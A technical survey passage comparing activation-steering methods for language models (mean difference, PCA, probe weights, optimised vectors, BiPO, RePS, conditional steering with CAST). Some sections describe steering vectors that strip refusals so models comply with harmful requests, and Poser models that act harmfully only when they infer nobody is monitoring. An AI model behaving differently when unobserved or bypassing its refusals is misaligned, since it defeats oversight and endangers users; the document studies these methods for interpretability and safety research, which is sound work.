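The general rule follows in a few lines. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the differences d, which records how they vary around their mean m. The principal component is the direction in which this matrix is largest, or its top eigenvector. Multiply each difference by a random sign ε, equally likely to be +1 or −1. The signed differences have mean zero, since the two signs cancel, and ε² is always 1. Their covariance is therefore

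E[(εd)(εd)ᵀ] = E[ddᵀ] = Σ + mmᵀ

The matrix mmᵀ is large only along m, so reversing signs adds the mean difference back into a calculation that would otherwise discard it. In the example, Σ has entries 0 and 1 on its diagonal, mmᵀ has 9 and 0, and their sum has 9 and 1, so the first principal component lies along the first axis. Alternating the signs has nearly the same effect as randomizing them when there are many pairs and their order is unrelated to their content.

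The principal component matches the mean difference m only if m is large compared with the other variation. If half the differences were (1, 3) and half were (1, −3), the mean would be (1, 0). Even if each difference were given a random sign, the covariance matrix would be diagonal with entries 1 and 9, so the principal component would still be (0, 1).

The multiple-choice pairs of CAA have this structure. The two inputs in a pair end in different letters, and Panickssery and colleagues found that the activations always separate by letter. If A is the matching answer for half the questions and B for the rest, each difference contains the behaviour plus or minus the contrast between the letters. Averaging the differences cancels the letter contrast, but without sign reversal the principal component captures it instead of the behaviour. Adding that vector would make the model favour one letter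 on every question, which would raise the score on half the questions and lower it on the other half, so the average would barely change. This is probably what happened in Im and Li's experiment. It would also explain why their two kinds of principal component had such similar scores, since the letter contrast can dominate the raw activations too.

### Which version each study used

Studies that report results for "PCA" apply it to different inputs. In the next table, S is the covariance of activations within the positive or negative group, and the formulas assume equal group sizes and mean-centered inputs.

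| Study and version | Input | Matrix that determines the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, functions | Differences with alternating signs | Σ + mmᵀ |
| Zou and colleagues, concepts | Differences between randomly paired texts | 2S + ½mmᵀ, before rescaling the differences |
| Tigges and colleagues | All activations together | S + ¼mmᵀ |
| Im and Li, "RepE" | Differences without sign reversal | Σ |
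| Im and Li, "Top PC" | All activations together | S + ¼mmᵀ |
| Xu and colleagues, "Center PCA" | Half of each difference, with both signs | ¼(Σ + mmᵀ) |
| Xu and colleagues, "Diff PCA" | Differences without sign reversal | Σ |

Im and Li label their principal component of the differences "RepE", after *Representation Engineering*, but their formula omits the alternating signs that Zou and colleagues used for functions, including when they steered models on TruthfulQA. One of Im and Li's theoretical objections depends on this omission. They point out that in an ideal dataset, where every difference is the same vector, the principal component is undefined because nothing varies. With alternating signs, half the differences would point the opposite way, and the principal component would recover the direction exactly.

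So the experiment is good evidence against taking the principal component of unsigned differences, but it doesn't test LAT as a steering method. Alternating the signs might not have improved the principal component's results on these questions, since the answer letters could still have influenced it more than the behaviour did. Repeating the experiment with alternating signs and all the vectors scaled to the same length would settle this.

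For concepts, LAT with random pairs is close to taking the principal component of the activations themselves. Two texts drawn at random differ in topic, wording and length as well as in the concept, so the first principal component may capture one of these other differences. On their question-answering benchmarks, Zou and colleagues found that a small fraction of runs did much worse than average because the component had captured some superficial feature. They also found that LAT could work better when the two texts in a pair differed only in the target concept, since subtraction then removes the shared content.

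Panickssery and colleagues justified the mean difference partly by citing evidence that it gives vectors similar to those from principal component analysis. The evidence comes from *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023), which found a cosine similarity of 0.946 between the two vectors in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. The activations were taken at the adjectives in artificial film reviews built from a single sentence template. Sentiment was the main thing that varied, so there was little other variation for the principal component to capture. A high similarity under these conditions doesn't imply a high similarity on data with a large irrelevant contrast, such as the answer letters in CAA.

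Even for sentiment, one vector worked better than the other. Tigges and colleagues tested both in Pythia-1.4B by replacing an activation's component along the vector with the value from a text of opposite sentiment. They measured how much of the difference between the model's predictions for the two texts this replacement produced.

| Direction | Artificial reviews | Real film-review phrases |
|---|---|---|
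| Mean difference | 73.9% | 27.5% |
| Principal component | 62.7% | 17.8% |
| Logistic-regression weights | 71.1% | 30.8% |
| Direction trained for this test | 109.8% | 47.0% |
| Random direction | 0.4% | 0.1% |

At the best layer, the mean difference beat the principal component by about 10 points on both datasets, and a direction trained by gradient descent beat every other direction.

Xu and colleagues, who introduced EasySteer, however, found one case in which a principal-component vector beat CAA at reducing hallucination on TruthfulQA. On Llama 3.1 8B, it raised multiple-choice accuracy from 50.6% to 62.7%, while CAA raised it only to 56.8%. On the smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B, CAA was slightly ahead, with 60.1% compared with 59.2%. CAA was also slightly ahead on both when the models wrote their own answers. Xu and colleagues do not specify whether they used EasySteer's signed or unsigned version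 of the principal-component method. Their contrast pairs were truthful and hallucinated answers, not single letters, so there may have been no large irrelevant contrast for the principal component to capture.

The principal component can therefore match or beat the mean difference on some data. But it is the riskier default, because it works only when the target behaviour is the largest source of variation, and the method includes no check for this. It also does not usually perform better. AxBench, a larger benchmark, likewise ranked the mean difference above both PCA and LAT for steering.

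### Using a classifier's weights as the vector

The fourth kind of vector in Im and Li's comparison consists of the weights of a linear probe trained to separate positive from negative activations. It is closely related to the mean difference. If training starts with all the weights w at zero, Im and Li show that the first step of gradient descent gives

w = (η/4N) · (Σh₊ − Σh₋)

Here Σ is a sum over the N pairs and η is the size of the step. After this step, w points exactly along the mean difference. Further training turns w away from it, because a classifier does better when it ignores directions in which activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons.

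The best classifier's weights can point in a very different direction from the mean difference. Suppose the group means differ by (3, 1), and within each group the variance is 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. If both groups are normally distributed, the best classifier divides each component of the mean difference by its variance, which gives (1/3, 1). Although the groups differ more along the first axis, the classifier relies mostly on the second because the first is noisy. The cosine similarity between its weights and the mean difference is only 0.6. These weights separate the groups well, but adding them to a negative example doesn't move it to where the positive ones are.

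Experiments mostly agree with this account. In Zou and colleagues' utility tests, logistic regression classified scenarios best, but adding or subtracting its weights hardly changed the model's text. Li and colleagues found that the mean difference was clearly better than probe weights for making LLaMA-7B truthful, and that the model tolerated stronger steering along it. With each vector at its best strength, the mean difference changed next-token probabilities more than four times as much as the probe weights did, so part of its advantage may come from stronger steering. In Tigges and colleagues' sentiment data, however, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.991 and, unsurprisingly, similar effects.

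Im and Li call their classifier vector "ITI", which is misleading. Li and colleagues used the mean difference for ITI except when comparing it with probe weights, and Panickssery and colleagues describe ITI as computing the mean difference in the same way as CAA. Im and Li also applied the classifier vector to the residual stream at one layer, whereas ITI steers selected attention heads. The score of 79.5 for corrigibility therefore applies to classifier weights, not to ITI.

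The classifier looks better in Im and Li's open-ended test, in which GPT-4 rated the model's replies from 0 to 10. They built new vectors from full written answers and measured the gap in ratings between adding and subtracting each vector. Averaged over seven behaviours, the gap was 1.7 points for the classifier and 1.1 for the mean difference. The classifier's higher average came mostly from corrigibility, where its gap was 7.6 points, compared with 2.3 for the mean difference. The mean difference had the larger effect on four behaviours and the classifier on three.

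One of the four wins for the mean difference is also doubtful. For refusal, the rating was 10 with the vector added and 9.6 with it subtracted, which counts as a small effect in the right direction. But subtracting the vector apparently made the model refuse far more often, because Panickssery and colleagues measured a rating of 4.6 without steering. The principal-component vectors, which had little effect on anything, left the rating at about 4.5.

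Im and Li also separately examined multiple-choice questions that the unsteered model already answered in the desired way. Adding the mean difference reduced the probability of that answer for all seven behaviours, by 44 points for corrigibility and 53 for "survival instinct". The classifier vector raised it for all seven, by 1 to 12 points. Im and Li attribute the drop to overshooting, because the mean difference moves negative examples to where the positive ones are and so moves already positive examples too far.

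That explanation is plausible, but the size of the drop is hard to reconcile with the main results. For corrigibility, the model chose the matching answer on 62% of questions whether Im and Li added or subtracted the principal component of the activations, so it probably chose that answer about as often without steering. If the probability fell by 44 points on those questions, the average over all questions could not exceed about 72%, even with perfect scores on the rest, but Im and Li report 85.7%. The two analyses may have used different coefficients, and until someone reruns them, the estimate of harm is less certain than the overall ranking.

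## Vectors found by optimisation: likelihood and preference objectives

Optimisation methods choose a vector by its effect on the model's output, whereas averaging and principal components compute one from recorded activations without measuring that effect. To optimise a vector v, researchers add it to the frozen model's activations and compute a loss, which is lower when the output is closer to what they want. They then use backpropagation, the algorithm that normally trains a model's weights, to find the gradient of this loss with respect to v, and adjust v step by step to reduce the loss.

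### A separate vector for every sentence

This approach is older than the averaging methods. In May 2022, more than a year before ActAdd, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, asked whether adding the right vector could make a frozen model write any sentence they chose. They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. For each target sentence x, they started from a random vector and adjusted it to maximise

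Σₜ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens of x; v)

This sum is the log-probability of the whole sentence when v is added. They then generated text with the steered model, taking the most probable token each time, and measured its overlap with the target using BLEU, which reaches 100 when two texts are identical.

The sentences came from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia. The model reproduced them perfectly when the vector was added at every token after the attention step of layer 6, and adding it at the first token alone still gave a BLEU score of 99.8. The score fell to 34.0 when vectors were added to the input embeddings, and to 6.7 when they were added just before the final conversion to probabilities.

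Subramani and colleagues also combined these vectors in an early form of the mean difference. They optimised one vector for each of 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. Adding 1.5 times this difference to the vector for "the desserts were very bland" made the model write "the desserts were very tasty", while a coefficient of 1 changed nothing. The method reversed sentiment about as well as several autoencoders built for that purpose, but larger coefficients often made the model repeat words.

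A drawback of controlling a model this way is that every new sentence requires its own run of gradient descent. The near-perfect recovery also suggests that a vector trained on a few examples may capture their wording instead of the behaviour they illustrate, since 768 numbers are enough to make a model produce a particular sentence. Subramani and colleagues found that vectors for similar sentences tended to be similar, so the vectors are not arbitrary codes, but this doesn't show that any of them would be useful on a different prompt.

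### Training one vector on many answers

A simple remedy is to train a single vector on many answers that show the same behaviour. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, call this a supervised steering vector (SSV). Given prompts x and answers y, it maximises

Σ log p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens of y; h + v)

where the sum runs over every token of every answer. This is the usual objective for supervised fine-tuning, except that only v changes.

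SSV uses only positive examples, so it has no equivalent of CAA's subtraction. Anything that makes the example answers more probable can enter v, including their length and style. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive answers used to train vectors for Gemma models, so an SSV could reduce its loss partly by making Gemma write more like GPT-4o-mini. A mean difference could also pick up the difference between the two models' writing, because Gemma wrote the negative answers. But SSV would pick up the writer's style even if a single writer other than Gemma had written both sets.

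Wu, Arora and colleagues restricted most of their vectors to length 1, but let SSV's length vary because they found it hard to steer with at that length. SSV came last among the steering methods in their benchmark. However, a vector trained on almost the same objective did far better in a later paper by some of the same researchers.

Their own method, rank-1 representation fine-tuning (ReFT-r1), keeps the likelihood objective and requires the same direction w to detect the concept. For each training text, it works as follows:

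1. Compute a detection score for every token, aᵢ = max(0, hᵢ·w), where hᵢ is that token's activation.
2. Average the k highest scores in the text to get a strength s.
3. Add s·w to the activation of every token.
4. Adjust w to reduce the loss below.

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens of y) + λ · Σ |aᵢ|

The first sum uses the steered model's probabilities. The second covers only tokens outside the top k and keeps their scores low, so that w responds strongly to a few tokens instead of weakly to all of them. The constant λ sets the weight of the second sum.

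The link between the two tasks limits which vectors training can find. If w has no positive dot product with any token's activations, every detection score is zero, so s is zero and the output doesn't change. A useful w therefore has to resemble activations the model already produces when it reads text about the concept. An SSV has no such constraint and could point in a direction that the model's activations never take.

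The strength s adapts to the text during training but not during steering, when Wu, Arora and colleagues add a multiple of w to each activation. They base the coefficient on the highest detection score they observed for that concept. In their tests, ReFT-r1 was the best steering vector and about as good as the mean difference at detection.

### How far a single example can go

The opposite strategy is to train on one prompt and test whether the vector works on others. Dunefsky and Cohan did this in *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* (2025), using three objectives. Promotion steering makes a chosen text more probable after the training prompt, suppression steering makes one less probable, and mixed steering does both. They used so little data because researchers may not know which inputs trigger a model's bad behaviour, in which case they can't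 collect contrast pairs.

Their first test used Poser, a set of models that other researchers had trained to respond to fictional scenarios. Some of these models choose a harmful action only when the scenario implies that nobody is monitoring them. Dunefsky and Cohan trained each vector on one such model, using a single scenario in which it behaved well. Adding the best vector made the model switch to the harmful action in 93.4% of the scenarios where it had behaved well, and subtracting it made the model switch to the harmless action in 83.4% of the scenarios where it had behaved badly. Poser's creators had tried CAA under a similar restriction, without examples of the bad behaviour, and their vector produced harmful choices whether they added or subtracted it.

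In the second test, the researchers tried to change whether a model refuses requests. They trained 24 vectors for Gemma-2-2B with the same settings, each on one example. The best made the model comply with 96.9% of the requests in a standard test set, but only three of the 24 exceeded 70%. For Llama 3.1 8B, they trained one vector, adjusted its strength after reading the outputs on a few validation prompts, and reached 93.1% compliance.

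These results show that an optimised vector can generalise from one example, but they don't show that it usually will. The Poser figures are for whichever of several vectors did best on the test scenarios, so a newly trained vector would probably do worse. The Llama result suggests that a few validation prompts are enough to identify a good vector, but someone who has those prompts has more than one example, so they no longer face quite the problem the method was meant to solve.

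A third experiment showed that an objective about particular words can leave the underlying behaviour in place. When the researchers began Gemma's answer with a false statement, such as Einstein being best known as a musician, the model usually continued with "Just kidding!" and corrected itself. The optimised vectors and a CAA vector both removed the phrase, but the model still gave the correct facts, now without any warning that it was contradicting its previous sentence. This counts as success only if the aim was to remove the phrase rather than the correction.

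*Steering Vectors Can Help LLM Judges Detect Subtle Dishonesty* later used the method to train a vector on one sample that makes a model answer more honestly. It then gave the steered answers to an LLM judge to help the judge spot manipulation in the original answers.

### Preference optimisation with BiPO

Training on pairs of answers is another way to separate a behaviour from the wording of its examples. The best-known method of this kind is bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), which Cao, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024). They objected to CAA's assumption that a model given an answer letter will represent the matching behaviour. To check it, they added the CAA vector to Llama 2 7B Chat and let the model continue writing after the letter.

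In one example, the question was whether to keep newly discovered gold secret. The supplied letter stood for keeping it secret, but the model wrote that it could not recommend this. Such mismatches were most common when the supplied answer was unethical, and they occurred in every training example in the data on harmful requests. Panickssery and colleagues had reported that the model typically justified the letter it was given. Both observations can be right, because many of CAA's questions concern milder behaviours. The objection is therefore serious mainly for behaviours that the model has learned to avoid.

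BiPO replaces the letters with full answers. Each training example has a question q, an answer r₊ that shows the target behaviour and an answer r₋ that shows the opposite. Let p be the probability that the original model gives to an answer and p_u the probability after adding a vector u. Define

Δ(u) = log [p_u(r₊ | q) / p(r₊ | q)] − log [p_u(r₋ | q) / p(r₋ | q)]

Δ(u) measures how much u shifts the model towards the target answer relative to the opposite one. It is zero when u is zero. The loss is

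L(v) = −E[log σ(d · β · Δ(d·v))]

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which rises from 0 to 1 as z increases, and d is +1 or −1 with equal probability for each batch. The constant β, which Cao and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how far the steered model moves from the original. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way to fine-tune models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, except that it adds d and trains v instead of the model's weights.

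The random sign d trains one vector to work in both directions. When d is +1, the loss falls as adding v favours the target answer more, and when d is −1, it falls as subtracting v favours the opposite answer more. Suppose a vector gives Δ = 10 whether it is added or subtracted, making the target answer more likely either way. With β = 0.1, its loss is 0.31 for d = +1 and 1.31 for d = −1. The average is 0.81, which is worse than the 0.69 of a zero vector. A vector that gives Δ = 10 when added and −10 when subtracted has a loss of 0.31 for both signs. Without the random sign, both nonzero vectors would have a loss of 0.31, so training would not favour the second.

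CAA has no such safeguard, and its sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score whether it was added or subtracted. It's less clear how much the random sign contributes to BiPO's results, because the paper's ablations vary the layer and the length of training but don't compare BiPO with a vector trained on the same loss with d fixed at +1.

### How BiPO compared with CAA

Cao and colleagues tested BiPO on Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B, at the same layers as CAA. They compared it with CAA and with a baseline that takes mean differences over free-form answers instead of letters. GPT-4 rated replies from 1 to 4 for four traits, including power-seeking and wealth-seeking, and BiPO produced a wider range of ratings than either baseline on both models. For power-seeking on Llama, the average rating was 1.67 without steering, 2.38 with the vector added and 1.20 with it subtracted. The effect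 on willingness to accept less helpful or honest goals was much smaller: adding the vector raised the average from 1.50 to 1.62.

The clearest difference was on 100 requests that Llama normally refuses. The model complied with 73% of them when the BiPO vector was added, but with none when the CAA or free-form mean-difference vector was added. On requests with adversarial text designed to defeat refusal, the unsteered model complied with 16%. Subtracting the CAA vector left compliance at 16%, while subtracting the free-form vector reduced it to 3% and subtracting the BiPO vector reduced it to 0%. Using full answers therefore explains some of BiPO's improvement over CAA on the second test but none on the first.

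These comparisons support the objection to answer letters, since BiPO helped most where the supplied letter and the model's own continuation disagreed most. They are weaker evidence of how large its advantage is elsewhere. BiPO and CAA vectors can also differ in length, so the same coefficient can steer the model more strongly with one than with the other.

Cao and colleagues also compared BiPO with LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the weight matrices, and found that BiPO could vary the model's power-seeking over a much wider range. The comparison was uneven, though, because they trained the LoRA for two passes through the data and the BiPO vector for 20.

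They found little sign of damage to general knowledge. MMLU accuracy was 45.9% without steering and between 45.4% and 46.0% with four different vectors. Another experiment suggests that the vectors were less specific than this implies. Adding the vectors for accepting worse goals and for hallucination together raised the hallucination rating to 3.24, compared with 2.64 for the hallucination vector alone. The paper presents this as synergy, but it could equally be a side effect of both vectors making the model more willing to go along with any suggestion in the question.

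### Policy gradients and the moment of choice

*Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) gives a more basic reason why reading activations can fail. The paper studies policies, which are models that choose actions in an environment. In its simplest example, a small network moves through a grid with two routes to a goal, and the steering is meant to make it prefer the upper one.

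CAA would average the activations over successful trips along each route and subtract one average from the other. But the network receives the same input at the fork whichever way it then turns, so its activation there is identical for both routes and the difference is zero. The activations differ only on later squares, so a mean difference over the whole trip encodes where the network has gone, which doesn't help it choose a route.

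Policy gradient steering uses the gradients of the actions instead. For trips made by the policy itself, the vector is

v = E[(G − b) · ∇ₕ log p(a | o)]

where o is what the network observes, a is the action it took, G is the total reward that followed, and b is a typical reward for comparison. The gradient ∇ₕ log p(a | o) is the direction in which to move the activation to make that action more probable. It differs between turning up and turning down, even though the activation is the same.

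In the experiment, the unsteered network took the upper route with probability 0.43. The probability was 0.41 with CAA, 0.82 with policy gradient steering and 0.86 with fine-tuning. Policy gradient steering needs only one round of gradients, without repeated updates to the vector. On chess puzzles it did about as well as LoRA while storing 1,152 numbers instead of 46,080.

The policy-gradient formula is closely related to BiPO. If whole answers replace actions, and G − b is +1 for preferred answers and −1 for rejected ones, the formula averages the gradients that make each preferred answer more likely and each rejected one less likely. BiPO starts from v = 0, where its loss has the same gradient, up to a constant factor, for either value of d, because the two factors of d multiply to 1. One step of ordinary gradient descent on BiPO's loss would therefore give the policy-gradient vector, and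 further steps would correct for what v has already changed.

Poupart and colleagues tested networks for gridworld, chess and football, not language models. The exact cancellation at the fork also doesn't occur in CAA, because CAA records activations after the answer letter, when the two inputs differ. But the letter comes after the choice, so a CAA vector may likewise represent an answer already given without making the model choose it. CAA's success with behaviours such as corrigibility shows that this isn't always a problem in language models.

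### What RePS changed in the loss

BiPO compares the steered model with the original one throughout training. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a mistake when the aim is a drastic change. For example, the original model is very unlikely to mention the Golden Gate Bridge when answering a programming question, so a loss that keeps the two models close discourages such answers. They propose reference-free preference steering (RePS) instead.

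Let y₊ be an answer that contains the concept and y₋ an ordinary answer to the same prompt, with lengths |y₊| and |y₋| in tokens. For positive steering, RePS computes

Δ₊ = (w₊/|y₊|) · log p(y₊ | x; h + c·v) − (1/|y₋|) · log p(y₋ | x; h + c·v)

and minimises −log σ(Δ₊). This differs from BiPO in several ways:

- The original model's probabilities no longer appear as denominators, so training doesn't hold the steered model close to the original.
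- Dividing by length makes Δ₊ depend on the average log-probability per token, so a long answer doesn't count for more than a short one.
- The weight w₊ is the amount by which the original model's log-probability for the ordinary answer exceeds that for the concept answer, with a minimum of 1. The harder it is to get the concept answer from the original model, the more it counts.
- The coefficient c is drawn at random from a set of positive values during training, so that the vector works at a range of strengths.

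The name "reference-free" is therefore slightly misleading, since the original model still sets the weight. That weight may also make RePS less of a preference method than it seems. As written, w₊ uses the log-probabilities of whole answers, which can easily differ by 40 or more. The concept answer's term would then count 40 times as much per token as the ordinary answer's, and minimising the loss would come close to maximising the likelihood of the concept answer.

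For suppression, RePS gives up BiPO's symmetry. It doesn't subtract v during training, but removes whatever positive component the activation has along v:

h → h − max(0, h·v)/‖v‖² · v

A second loss term, −log σ(Δ₋), then favours the ordinary answer over the concept one. This makes sense for a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no opposite. An activation with no component along v should give an ordinary answer, and pushing it further from the concept has no clear meaning. However, Wu, Yu and colleagues suppress concepts after training by subtracting multiples of v, which this half of the loss did not train the vector for.

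They trained steering vectors with all three objectives on the same data, with equal tuning effort. On Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, RePS scored 0.892 out of 2, the likelihood objective 0.788 and BiPO 0.217. On Gemma-3-12B, RePS scored 1.230 and the likelihood objective 1.219, a smaller gap. RePS thus behaves much more like likelihood training than like BiPO, as the size of w₊ would suggest.

BiPO got its very low score in a different setup from the original paper's. The original training data paired each behaviour with its opposite, while here the second answer was an ordinary one. With d = −1, BiPO would train v so that subtracting it favours an ordinary answer. The model was already likely to give that answer, so it is a poor guide to where v should point. Most of the concepts were also topics to insert into unrelated answers, not traits like power-seeking. The result shows that BiPO is a bad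 choice for that task, but not which method is better for the traits that Cao and colleagues studied.

Two later papers, *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) and *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), use only the positive half of RePS. The second trains likelihood and preference vectors at the same layer as a mean-difference vector to compare how they work. *YaPO* (2026) combines preference optimisation with the features of a sparse autoencoder and uses BiPO as a baseline.

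### BiPO in other researchers' hands

The most substantial independent use of BiPO comes from psychology. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) wanted to vary how strongly a chatbot seeks a personal relationship with its user. They kept BiPO's loss unchanged, including β = 0.1, but applied it to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, ten times the size of the models in the original paper. Their training data included multi-turn conversations.

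Before the main trials, which involved 3,534 people, a separate group of 297 rated the steered models. Relationship-seeking rose linearly as the coefficient went from −1 to +1, with no significant trend in the text's coherence. This is good evidence that BiPO can work on a larger model and a new trait, as judged by people. It also supports using vectors that work in both directions, because the trials needed a smooth scale from cold to warm.

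But Kirk and colleagues found that vector through a long selection process that few people who want a steering vector will repeat. They first tried coefficients from −20 to 20, found that only −2 to 2 was stable, and then chose a layer and training length using 1.2 million scores from an LLM judge.

Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja at Google DeepMind found that BiPO vectors raised TruthfulQA scores by more than 10% on the first version of Gemini 1.5, but did not beat the prompting baselines on the second version, where those baselines were much stronger.

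### Training costs and overfitting

Computing a mean difference takes one forward pass through the model for each input. Optimisation also requires backward passes, from the output down to the steered layer, and repeats both many times. For the power-seeking vector on Llama 2, CAA would process each of the 642 training pairs once. BiPO went through them 20 times in batches of four, which makes about 3,200 updates. The amount of data and tuning varies widely between studies:

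| Study | Examples for one vector | Training and tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Subramani and colleagues | 1 sentence | A new optimisation for every sentence |
| Dunefsky and Cohan | 1 prompt | Up to 24 vectors for one behaviour, each from a different run |
| Wu, Yu and colleagues (RePS) | 72 pairs of answers | 72 or 168 tuning runs for each objective and type of intervention |
| Cao and colleagues (BiPO) | 307 to 700 questions | 1 to 20 passes through the data on one GPU |
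| Kirk and colleagues (BiPO) | 15,896 pairs of answers | 32 vectors on eight GPUs |

Optimisation doesn't always need more examples than averaging, since CAA also used hundreds of questions per behaviour. Preference methods do need better examples, because somebody has to write both the preferred and the rejected answer in full. Training a single vector takes modest compute, and Cao and colleagues did it on one GPU. Most of the compute goes into tuning, because the learning rate and the number of passes matter as well as the layer and coefficient.

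Overfitting is harder to deal with, because a low training loss doesn't reveal it. *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions* (2026) blames it for the unnatural text that optimised vectors sometimes produce, and argues that methods should find the mechanism a model already uses instead of forcing a preferred output on it. The paper's method, Concept DAS, runs the model on two inputs, one with the concept and one without. It then replaces the component of one activation along a learned direction w with the value from the other:

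h → h + (w·h′ − w·h) · w

Here h′ is the activation from the other input and w has length 1. Training adjusts w until the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens match those it should give for the other input. Because the new value comes from a real activation, the intervention stays within the range the model normally produces, while a vector of unrestricted length may fall outside it.

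Bao (2026), presenting the method, reports how well it could both induce and suppress refusal, on a combined scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Concept DAS | RePS | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 46 | 91 | 37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 89 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91 | 86 | 11 |

Both trained methods did much better than the mean difference, which could induce refusal but hardly suppress it. Concept DAS was slightly ahead of RePS on the two Llama models and far behind on Phi. On Phi, RePS also lowered the TruthfulQA score by 2.9 points, compared with 0.2 for Concept DAS and 1.4 for the mean difference. RePS's larger drop may be partly because it changed the model's behaviour more, so it would be fairer to compare vectors that suppress refusal equally well.

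## Conditional steering: deciding when and how strongly to steer

Adding the same vector to every input causes problems when the behaviour suits only some of them. A vector that makes a model refuse requests for malware also makes it refuse requests for recipes. In one experiment, adding a refusal vector to Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter chat model, raised its refusal rate from 19% to 98% on harmful requests and from 1% to 92% on harmless ones.

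Conditional methods replace the constant coefficient c with a strength g that depends on the activation:

h → h + g(h)·v

An early version is the piece-wise operation that Zou and colleagues included in *Representation Engineering*:

h → h + sign(h·v)·v

The sign is +1 when the dot product is positive and −1 when it is negative, so the piece-wise operation pushes each activation further towards the side it is already on. With a harmfulness vector, this should make harmful and harmless requests easier to distinguish in later layers. But zero is an arbitrary threshold. Activations share a large offset, as Jorgensen and colleagues showed, so h·v may have the same sign for nearly every input. In that case, the operation nearly always adds, or nearly always subtracts, the same constant vector.

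### How CAST works

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use one vector to recognise the type of request and another to change the response. Their method, conditional activation steering (CAST), works as follows:

1. Build a behaviour vector v. Attach typical openings of refusals and of compliant answers to 100 ordinary instructions, which gives 10,000 contrast pairs. Average the activations over each opening, subtract the overall mean and take the first principal component.
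2. Build a condition vector u in the same way, but from prompts alone. For harmfulness, Lee and colleagues used 4,050 machine-written harmful requests and as many harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They averaged activations over all the tokens of each prompt.
3. Score a new prompt by the cosine similarity between its activation h and the projection of h onto u. (In practice, they also apply a tanh function to the projection.)
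4. Search the first half of the layers for the layer and threshold θ that best separate the harmful training prompts from the harmless ones. The search also determines whether to steer above or below the threshold.
5. Compute the score once, while the model processes the prompt. If the score is on the right side of θ, add α·v at the chosen later layers for every token the model generates. Otherwise, change nothing.

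Suppose activations have two dimensions, u is (1, 0), and the rule is to steer when the score exceeds 0.5. A request for a threatening letter has the activation (3, 4), whose projection onto u is (3, 0). The score is the cosine similarity between the activation and its projection, which is 3/5, or 0.6, so the refusal vector is added. A request to name two countries that use the euro has the activation (5, 12). Its score is 5/13, or 0.38, so the model answers normally.

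An activation of (−3, 4) would also score 0.6, because its projection changes sign too. Without the tanh, the score is the absolute value of the cosine similarity between h and u. Ignoring the sign is convenient because a principal component's sign is arbitrary, but a low score can indicate harmful prompts as easily as a high one. For Hermes 2 Pro, the best rule was to steer when the score at layer 7 fell below 0.048.

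### What the gate achieved

Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 harmful and 500 harmless requests not used to build the vectors. The table shows the percentage of requests refused without steering, with the refusal vector always added, and with the gate.

| Model | Harmful: unsteered | Always | Gated | Harmless: unsteered | Always | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
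| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo 7B | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |

The behaviour vector is the same with and without the gate, so the low refusal rates on harmless requests are due entirely to the gate. The gate also misses some harmful requests, which lowers the refusal rate on them by 7 to 16 points in six of the seven models. For Hermes 2 Pro, the figures imply that the gate applied the vector to roughly 81% of harmful requests and 1.5% of harmless ones, assuming its errors were independent of which requests the model would have refused anyway. A gate can't make up for a weak behaviour vector. Danube refused only 77%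 of harmful requests even when the vector was always on.

The absolute refusal rates for harmful requests are probably too high. Lee and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if a classifier labelled it as one or if it contained any of a list of words and phrases, including "sorry", "illegal", "harmful" and "violence". An answer that helps with a crime may well mention that the crime is illegal, and it would then count as a refusal. This matters less for the comparison between gated and ungated steering, because both were scored the same way.

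Lee and colleagues also warn that CAST is "highly sensitive" to its layer, threshold and direction of comparison. Useful thresholds for Hermes 2 Pro lay between 0 and 0.1, while the harmfulness condition for Zephyr worked best between 0.4 and 0.6. Settings for one model therefore don't indicate what will work for another, so anyone using CAST needs labelled prompts to repeat the search for each model.

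The condition can be a topic instead of harmfulness. Lee and colleagues built condition vectors for topics such as legal opinions and health advice, and joined them into rules such as "refuse if the request concerns hate speech or legal opinions". Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse requests on every topic except one. This worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, apparently because hate speech is less similar to the other topics.

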